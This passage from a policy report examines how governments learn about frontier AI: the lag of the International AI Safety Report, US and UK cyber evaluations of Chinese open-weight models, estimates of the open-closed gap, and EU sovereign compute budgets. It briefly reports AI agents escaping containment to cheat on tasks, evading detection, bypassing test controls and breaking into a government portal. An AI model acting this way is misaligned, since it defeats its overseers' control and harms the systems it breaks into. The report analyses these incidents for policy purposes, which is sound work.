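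### Where the evidence comes from

The reference list allows a rough check on how independent the evidence is. The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk next to any source that a for-profit AI company published, or that has more than half of its authors at one. Its section on current capabilities cites 88 different sources, including those in captions. The table sorts these by asterisk and publisher, with the remainder in the last row. The counts were made by hand and do not come from the report.

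| Kind of source | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies (marked with an asterisk) | 32 | 36% |
| Independent evaluators (METR 4, Epoch AI 1) | 5 | 6% |
| Government AI safety institutes | 0 | 0% |
| Universities and others | 51 | 58% |

A little over half of the 32 company sources come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Some company work, including two papers on medical diagnosis with mostly Google authors, also lacks the asterisk.

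Which claims the companies' sources support matters more than their overall share. The paragraph on what the best systems can do, from science exams to video, cites ten sources. Nine have an asterisk, and the tenth is a news article in *Nature* about Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's results in a mathematics competition. In the part on limitations, only 8 of 30 sources have an asterisk. The report therefore relies on the developers for what frontier models can do, and mostly on academics for what they can't. That is hard to avoid when the developers have the newest models first, but it means a government reading about a new capability is often reading the company's own result at second hand.

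It is surprising that no AI safety institute appears among the 88 sources, given that AISI houses the secretariat. One reason is that AISI had published few of its results before its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out in December 2025, just after the cut-off. (Other sections may draw more on the institutes, since much of their testing concerns cyber and biological risks.)

The International AI Safety Report includes evidence beyond what companies publish. On software development, it cites three studies, two of them from industry, in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster. It also cites a trial by METR in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up while it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so the number is out of date. But a ministry that had read only the companies' studies would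 not have known that the productivity gains were disputed.

The International AI Safety Report also includes findings that developers have little reason to advertise. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. Newer models may do better, but an official in Addis Ababa would want to know this before putting a chatbot in a public service.

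### A gold medal, six months later

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. OpenAI had not released its model, which was experimental. The result appeared in the full report on 3 February 2026, about six and a half months later. The October update, three months after the Olympiad, had already described the step-by-step reasoning that made such results possible.

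By February, frontier models had improved. According to the International AI Safety Report, the length of software tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time had been doubling about every seven months. As a rough estimate from that trend, the newest models in February could handle tasks nearly twice as long as those the previous July's models could.

The report then continues to age until the next edition. By early December 2026 its evidence was at least a year old, and the same trend implies that task lengths more than tripled over twelve months. Some of its statements were out of date well before then. In February the report listed maths and science problems "that require novel insight" among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By 21 July, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI developments, was covering the solution of a longstanding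 open problem in mathematics.

The passage on loss of control held up less well. In February the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control with no clear way of regaining it. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, Bengio told diplomats that AI agents had "escaped their individual containment" to cheat on tasks and had tried to avoid detection. The February judgement is still strictly correct, because the companies regained control of their agents. The report had also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in tests. But an official who remembered only the headline finding would have been badly prepared for the summer's incidents.

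Direct access is much faster than the report. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026. If the report's third edition follows the same calendar as the first two, governments will read about Astra in it in early 2027, perhaps five months after the release.

Bengio tried to address the timing problem with Key Updates. He called the first one a "bridge" to the next full edition, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. In 2025, the updates cut the longest gap between publications to about nine months. But there is no sign of one between February and early December 2026, a period that included Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra. The second edition acknowledges that reviews like it are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field".

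### What governments have done with it

Australia is the clearest documented case of a government using the report. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources republished the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on its website, with a summary and the names of the Australian contributors, and did the same with the November update in *Second key update* (2025). Australian officials, companies and journalists thus got the findings from their own government.

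The department last updated both pages on 1 June 2026. Eighteen days later, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal. The International AI Safety Report could not have warned the Australian government about the break-in. It lists models used inside companies as a gap in the public evidence, and its writers have about as little information on those models as the governments they write for.

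India used the report more as a diplomatic text. In one of the forewords, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised tests for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act once a model reaches a set threshold. He also asked other countries for fair access to computing power and data. The writers avoid policy recommendations, so governments with different aims can cite the report.

It is harder to find a government that changed a law, a purchase or a security measure because of the report. Such influence could easily go unrecorded, as when an adviser reads a chapter before a meeting. Panel members probably benefit more than ordinary readers because they see the draft early, can question the writers and may get to know the specialists on each subject. For Rwanda or the Philippines, that may be more useful than the published text if their nominee talks to the ministries at home.

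### A second panel with the same problem

Governments gained another shared source in July 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released its preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security and human rights. All 193 UN member states could discuss it in Geneva a week later, at a meeting that Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes as informed by the panel's work. The panel therefore reaches many governments that never nominated anyone to the International AI Safety Report.

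The UN-backed panel has also reacted faster. In September, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, it warned about AI agents that had bypassed test controls in that incident (IBTimes UK, *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls*, 2026). Governments that followed the news already knew of the incident, so the warning gave them an expert judgement but no new information.

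The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difficulty an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may choose the wrong measures, and one that waits for firm evidence may be left exposed. The UN panel adds that clear evidence may come too late to act on. Both groups of scientists would presumably reply to critics of slow, cautious reports that a government has to decide under uncertainty anyway, and does better if it knows which claims are solid. That is a good reason to read the reports, but also a reason to get evidence sooner, which neither group can do for a government.

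If developers and institutes showed the report's writers unpublished results in confidence, the report would be more up to date and might cover internal models. But readers could not trace claims based on these results to their source, and a government that doubted a finding would have to trust the writers as well as the company. At the moment, an official in any country can look up any of the report's 1,451 references and see whether a developer wrote it.

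## How do other governments learn about Chinese frontier AI?

Foreign governments have no known access agreements with Chinese developers, but they don't need them to test many of the strongest Chinese models. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, so anyone can run these models on their own machines. Testers can remove the refusals themselves instead of asking for a version without safeguards, and the company can't watch the tests or withdraw the model. Governments can therefore learn very little about a Chinese model before its release but a lot after. Most of the detailed public assessments come from the United States.

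Outsiders have already tested these models without anyone's permission. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology, and it refused none of them. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested the next version, GLM-5.3, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

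Running a model is harder than downloading it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese news site IT Home). An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an institute would need about ten chips just to hold the compressed model and about forty for the full one. It could rent the chips, but it would also need engineers who can get a model that large to work properly.

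### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, whose mission includes assessing "adversary" systems, has been publishing on Chinese models since 2025. In its first evaluation, it concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An Indian or French official might reasonably discount a finding announced this way, but CAISI has since explained its methods in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

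The most useful example is the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published on 1 May. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to rule out a setup error. It used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, it borrowed a method from the analysis of school exams, which gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

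p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted all the results, weighting each field equally. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has a chance of about 75% and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind because it found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

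DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. A model may have been trained on public questions, but not on private ones. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But allies can't rerun PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI on the tests that show the largest gaps between the models.

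CAISI continued to publish reports on some Chinese models during the halt in its public reports that began in June 2026. It published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, and judged it probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber at its release. A joint assessment with AISI followed in July, and NIST lists a later publication on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. Allies therefore lost less information than it first appeared, because they still got American reports on important Chinese models.

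### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

AISI made its own measurement in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from non-expert to expert, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best closed models released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

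The other test was AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI has only a few such networks, so it treats this test as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

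Together, the results give the gap of four to seven months. The earlier, previously unpublished figure of six to ten months comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warned that the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

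Other institutes could afford to repeat this test. At list prices, one run through the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the two Claude models. It would be harder to build a realistic network and hire people who can tell whether the model got stuck or the software failed.

### Kimi K3, before the weights were out

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI didn't wait. On 23 July they published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gives these results:

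| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench (41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome) | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was well behind on average, but it completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. No model had done that before Mythos Preview did in April. By that measure, a Chinese model caught up in about three months, although the best closed models now succeed in six or seven attempts out of ten. Defenders have reason to care about even one success because an attacker can keep trying.

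The early test was also incomplete. The institutes ran only some of their cyber evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. One possible difficulty with testing on a developer's servers is that private test questions would pass through them. British testers had a similar worry about American companies in 2023, but they had an agreement about logs.

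AISI and CAISI ran the American models in this comparison with their system-level safeguards disabled, which most governments can't do. If a ministry compared K3 with the public version of an American model, the American model's filters would block many of the hacking tasks, and K3 might look closer to the frontier than it is, or even ahead. Measuring how far behind a Chinese model is in cyber capabilities therefore requires cooperation from American developers, even though nobody needs permission to test the Chinese model.

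### Why do the estimates range from three to eight months?

The most recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is also one of the shortest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison using an index of cyber ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. AISI's earlier Frontier AI Trends Report gave a general lag of four to eight months, based on outside data.

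| Source | Published | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | December 2025 | General ability, outside data | 4–8 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
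| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement is real, because open models lag more in some skills than in others. Epoch AI found a general gap of four months, but about seven months on a visual test in which models interpret photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

The measured gap is also wider when benchmark questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8–10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4–6 months behind on public ones. This partly explains why CAISI's estimate is twice Epoch AI's from the same month, without assuming bias at CAISI. It also suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap.

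The measured gap depends on the date used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though its score had not changed. Counted from 24 October, when Moonshot first offered the model through its own service, the gap was about 53 days. A government worried about criminals with their own copy should count from the release of the weights, while one that wants to know how good Chinese developers are should count from the October launch, or preferably from an earlier date that only Moonshot knows.

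Different tests can rank the same model differently. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, had scored the model above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. IT Home reported that it came 13th in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions.

The AISI and Epoch AI cyber figures are the most relevant to a cyber agency, which would be wise to plan for the short end of the range. The general estimates are more useful to an economics ministry that wants to know when cheap models can do a given office task. None of the figures compares unreleased models, and Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

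### What Moonshot kept back

A model released with open weights may be less capable than what its developer can build. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking skills (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). The company removed security-related material from two stages of training and measured the effect with an internal test of writing working attacks on software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0% (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

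This is a useful disclosure, and few developers have published anything like it. It means Moonshot has had a better hacking model than the one foreign institutes can download. Nobody outside the company can check the two figures, because both the test and the stronger version are private. The difference is fairly small, so the released model is still good at writing attacks. Moonshot argues that the released model doesn't advance the frontier, because it is still behind closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months.

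### Counting chips from satellite images

Chips and data centres give some warning of what developers might train next. Governments can study them without the developer's help, and so can researchers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia in several steps:

1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and picked out four buildings with dense cooling equipment. They excluded a zone with few cooling towers, because powerful AI chips give off a lot of heat.
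2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.
3. They looked for signs of use. One image appeared to show water vapour over a cooling tower, and another had coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that the blades were turning. Three buildings seemed to be running.
4. From estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with four months from sale to installation, they worked out which chips were probably inside: about 105,000 of the Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.
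5. They converted these into the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

That last estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of the range, the site would be much smaller than the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has about 14 times the central estimate. The researchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

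Satellite images don't show who uses the chips, or for what. A data center could be training one large model or answering millions of customers' questions. The estimates also miss Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and smuggled chips are hard to trace. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chip counts are also a poor guide to how capable the next model will be. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's new computing power, but the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came within about three months of the frontier on one index.

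### Papers, accounts and regulators

Chinese developers publish a fair amount about how they build models. IT Home could report that K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time and that Moonshot had replaced part of the model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another, with a version that needs less computation. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is mainly a launch announcement, and Maier notes that it has no information on training data or computing power. Z.ai and another developer, MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they have to publish accounts showing how much they spend and earn. Research centres such as CSET in Washington and MERICS in Berlin translate or analyse Chinese policy documents. The documents can show what Beijing wants from its companies, but not how advanced a particular model is.

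Regulators have had less success with direct questions. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The questions were about privacy, so full answers would have told Italy little about the model's abilities. The EU's AI Office has a better legal basis because the AI Act also binds Chinese providers. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk. Some of the companies the office questioned in August 2026 were in Asia, but it hasn't said whether any were Chinese.

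Governments with large intelligence services presumably know more, but what reaches the public is mostly general. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The warning gave no details about particular Chinese developers.

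### The distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor.

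Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed American official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors.

Other governments have a practical interest in how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation. If distillation is the main reason for that progress, blocking it should widen the gap with American models and give cyber defenders more time. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months, with export controls on chips adding to the effect of the crackdown on distillation. If Chinese developers owe their progress mostly to their own work, defenders can't count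 on the extra time.

Allies can check little of this themselves. The best evidence is in the American companies' records of which accounts asked which questions, and a foreign government sees those only if a company or Washington shares them. An institute could look for American models' turns of phrase in a Chinese model's answers, but the internet is full of text written by American models, so a Chinese model could have picked up these phrases without distillation. Allies could also wait to see whether the next Chinese models fall further behind, but that would take months, and they would struggle to separate the effect of the distillation crackdown from that of the tighter chip controls.

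The indirect evidence of distillation is mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain K3's weakness at writing exploits. This is plausible because public American models often refuse to write them, which would leave a copier with few examples to learn from. But Moonshot attributed K3.1 Pro's hacking skills to security material in its own training data and to its own practice tasks. Moonshot is one of the accused companies, so its account needs some caution too. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for how Z.ai keeps pace with much larger American rivals is that the company is very good at what it does.

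### Few direct contacts

China takes part in some international work on AI safety, including the Bletchley declaration and the panel behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, Zhipu. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but China does not belong to those institutes' international network.

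These contacts let scientists and officials discuss risks, but no Chinese developer is publicly known to have given a foreign institute a model before its launch. There is also no known arrangement for Chinese companies to tell foreign governments about accidents in testing. If a Chinese company's AI agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal, Australia might have had to work out by itself where the attack came from.

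Governments outside China also can't tell which models Moonshot or DeepSeek are using internally, or what those models can do. American developers sometimes give hints about their internal models in a risk report or system card. For Chinese models, foreign officials mostly wait for the weights, with no guarantee that developers will keep releasing them. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek also withheld theirs, institutes would have to test models through the companies' own services, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 in July, and the companies could cut off access at any time.

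## Does a national AI programme give a government first-hand knowledge?

A country learns how models are made by building one, but it learns much less about what OpenAI or Anthropic will release next, because national models are well behind the frontier and public programmes have a small fraction of a frontier developer's computing power. A ministry that mainly wants to know what is coming would probably do better to hire people who can test American and Chinese models. A national programme does give a government a model that no foreign company can cut off. That independence became more appealing to Europeans in June 2026, when an American order took Anthropic's two newest models away from foreign users for 18 days.

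### Four things called sovereign AI

A state can own computing power, train models at home, adapt foreign open-weight models, or employ people who can do frontier work. Politicians call all of these sovereign AI, but a government learns different things from each.

A government that owns a data centre learns what chips and electricity cost and who wants to use them. It can also run the largest open-weight models on its own hardware, which helps if its testers want to examine a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. It learns nothing about unreleased models in San Francisco. It also still depends on the United States, since the new European data centres will run on Nvidia's chips and software, which remain under American corporate and legal control, as The Innovator's *Focus On AI* points out.

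Training a model at home teaches more, because the engineers see which data help, how a run fails, and at what stage an ability appears. They can test the model before anyone has added safeguards, and keep every intermediate version. Officials who work with them become harder to mislead about what a developer could have measured or noticed. But a model trained in a country does not necessarily belong to its government. Mistral, for example, is a private company, and the French state does not automatically get to see its unreleased models.

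Adapting a foreign open-weight model costs far less than building one. A ministry can train it further on its own documents and find out how well it handles Hungarian tax law or Tamil medical questions, though it usually doesn't find out what was in the original training data. Adapting a model can also give a government a closer view of the frontier than building one would, because the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model on one index of general ability in early December 2026, and no European model is known to be that close.

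Skilled people can use all of these, and can also interpret information from others. Somebody who has evaluated frontier models can read a system card and see which test is missing. But this knowledge goes out of date within a year or two unless the person keeps working on new models, and the developers pay much better than ministries do.

### What the EU is buying

The EU has spent mostly on computing power. It funds 19 "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers, and on 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and about four times the power of the largest data centres now running in the EU. The chips will be American. The EU and its member states would pay €10 billion of the plan's roughly €30 billion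 cost, and private investors would pay the rest. Only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened.

The EU's existing shared supercomputers are respectable by scientific standards. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), from the body that runs them, puts JUPITER, in Germany, among the ten most powerful in the world. Alice Recoque, in France, is due in 2027. But supercomputer rankings mostly leave out AI companies' data centres, so a place in the top ten is weak evidence of the ability to train a frontier model.

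In February 2026 the European Commission also opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which will fund one project to train a frontier model, according to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The model must have at least 400 billion parameters. CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) describes the aim as European models that can outperform the current state of the art worldwide. Granted AI, a site that lists grants, reports that the prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, and that the resulting models should be open and available to public authorities. Openness would let any European ministry inspect the model instead of relying on the winner's account of it.

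Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, has a programme to create at least three European frontier AI labs and took applications until 1 June 2026 (SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI applications open*).

The best available estimate of how far Europe is behind still comes from Mistral's Medium 3, released in May 2025, which trailed Anthropic by about seven months on Epoch AI's scale. This estimate covers only one model, and the gap may have changed since.

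### Programmes elsewhere

Switzerland's Apertus model is unusually easy to inspect. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with its weights, code and detailed documentation of its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. Swiss officials can therefore find out almost anything about how Apertus was made, but studying it will not show them what the newest American models can do.

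India and South Korea have paid for computing power and left the training to companies. The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore (then roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. The mission subsidises chips for Indian developers, including Sarvam AI, which presented a model with 105 billion parameters at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. South Korea picked five teams in August 2025 to compete for public support. In January 2026 it dropped two of them, including Naver Cloud, which had used a component from a Chinese model. To run the contest, Korean officials had to decide what counts as a home-grown model and examine the entries closely enough to tell whether they qualified. That gave them some first-hand knowledge of AI models, though not of frontier ones.

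Japan's GENIAC programme has subsidised developers' computing costs since 2024. It supports a range of models, many of them specialised. The UK has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British AI companies. The British government gets its knowledge of American models from AISI, which is separate from that unit.

Few of these national models appear in the comparisons that measure the gap between frontier models in months, so it is hard to give a figure like Mistral's for how far Apertus or the Indian and Korean models lag. The computing power available to their developers suggests that these models are further behind than the best Chinese models, but it does not show by how much.

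### How much training can the Grand Challenge afford?

The EU's model competition is specific enough for a rough calculation. The computing available for a training run is:

operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

EuroHPC has several kinds of chips, so suppose that all its machines together equal 40,000 Nvidia H100s. (JUPITER alone has about 24,000 chips of a similar class.) The winner's 2.5% is then 1,000 H100s. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and 40% of that is a reasonable rate in training. Over a year of 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the winner gets:

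1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) = 1.3 × 10^25 operations

This is about 60% of the estimate for GPT-4, and it would put the EU's flagship project only just above the AI Act's threshold for a model with systemic risk.

American developers no longer publish how much computing they use for their largest models, so the table's estimate for them is based on hardware. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips. The estimate is based on the assumption that a developer uses a quarter of it for 100 days.

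| Training run | H100 equivalents | Time | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge winner | 1,000 | 1 year | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| One EU gigafactory, all chips | 100,000 | 100 days | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| A quarter of Colossus 2 | 280,000 | 100 days | 9.7 × 10^26 |

The American run would be about 75 times larger than the European one. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but the American run would still be at least 25 times larger.

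The computing budget also explains why the competition's organisers encourage a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token. If all 400 billion parameters worked on every token, 1.3 × 10^25 operations would cover only about 5 trillion tokens, a third of what Apertus was trained on. With 40 billion active at a time, the same budget covers more than 50 trillion.

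A model trained this way in 2026 should be much better than GPT-4, because methods have improved. But American developers have these methods too, along with far more computing power. If a new ability first appears in models trained with 10^27 operations, the Grand Challenge team is very unlikely to be the first to see it. The team's best chance of being first would be with an ability that came from a new idea rather than from scale.

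A gigafactory would come much closer. Its chips will probably be faster than H100s, so it could perhaps match the American run in the table if it devoted all of them to one model, but the sites have not been built. The *Frontier AI Initiative*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would have the gigafactories supply the computing power and countries pool their resources to reach the scale of frontier development. A one-off grant could help them reach the frontier briefly, but to stay there they would have to increase their budget as fast as American developers do. If American developers doubled their spending every year, a budget that matched theirs in one year would cover half the cost in the next year and a quarter in the year after.

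### Europe after the June cut-off

The Commission's package on technological sovereignty included €200 billion of private investment, according to The National's *Making our own choices EU announces blueprint for technology sovereignty* (2026). The Commission presented it on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order, so the order didn't cause the policy, but it gave the policy's supporters their best example. On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and that Europe was "not a security risk" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)).

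The most detailed response came from the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) says the order made the much-discussed threat of a "kill switch", the power to turn off a service remotely, a reality. The Council saw the order as a further step after earlier cases. The American company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services when the US sanctioned him. The Council thought a long or large-scale cut-off of ordinary office software unlikely, but saw frontier models as strategic assets to which Washington now attached conditions.

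The Council also drew some practical conclusions:

- On computing power, data centres in France would not stop the US from switching off American services, and would do little for independence if American companies used most of them.
- On models, it would be risky to give up development and only build applications. Europe should reserve part of its public computing power for frontier research.
- On people, American restrictions on foreign nationals gave European labs a chance to recruit. But there were very few places in France to do frontier work, apart from exceptions such as Mistral and AMI Labs, the start-up of the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

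The note describes the suspension as applying to users outside the US, but Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too. A European model would still have been useful during those 18 days if it had been good enough. The Council was most worried about losing cybersecurity models like Mythos, and a weaker model is a poor replacement for those because an attacker may have a stronger one.

The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (July 2026) similarly reports that more than 100 experts whom the AI Office gathered in April considered non-frontier models "an imperfect substitute" for frontier ones. The experts wanted the EU both to build its own capabilities and to secure access to foreign models, and thought the next one to two years could be decisive. Their findings are not the Commission's official position.

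On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave Europe 12 to 18 months. Snabe chairs Siemens' supervisory board and once ran the software company SAP. His appointment drew complaints about a conflict of interest because Siemens had lobbied for weaker AI rules (The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*). He had planned to deliver a report in March 2027 but published a "blueprint" early because AI was moving so fast (EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*, 2026).

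According to the passage quoted in B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, Europe has 12 to 18 months to build momentum if it wants to lead in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. Some headlines, such as Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), made this sound like a deadline for matching American models. Snabe considers Europe "far behind" in developing AI but still able to gain a lot from using it. He does recommend European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity, as well as a European design house for chips.

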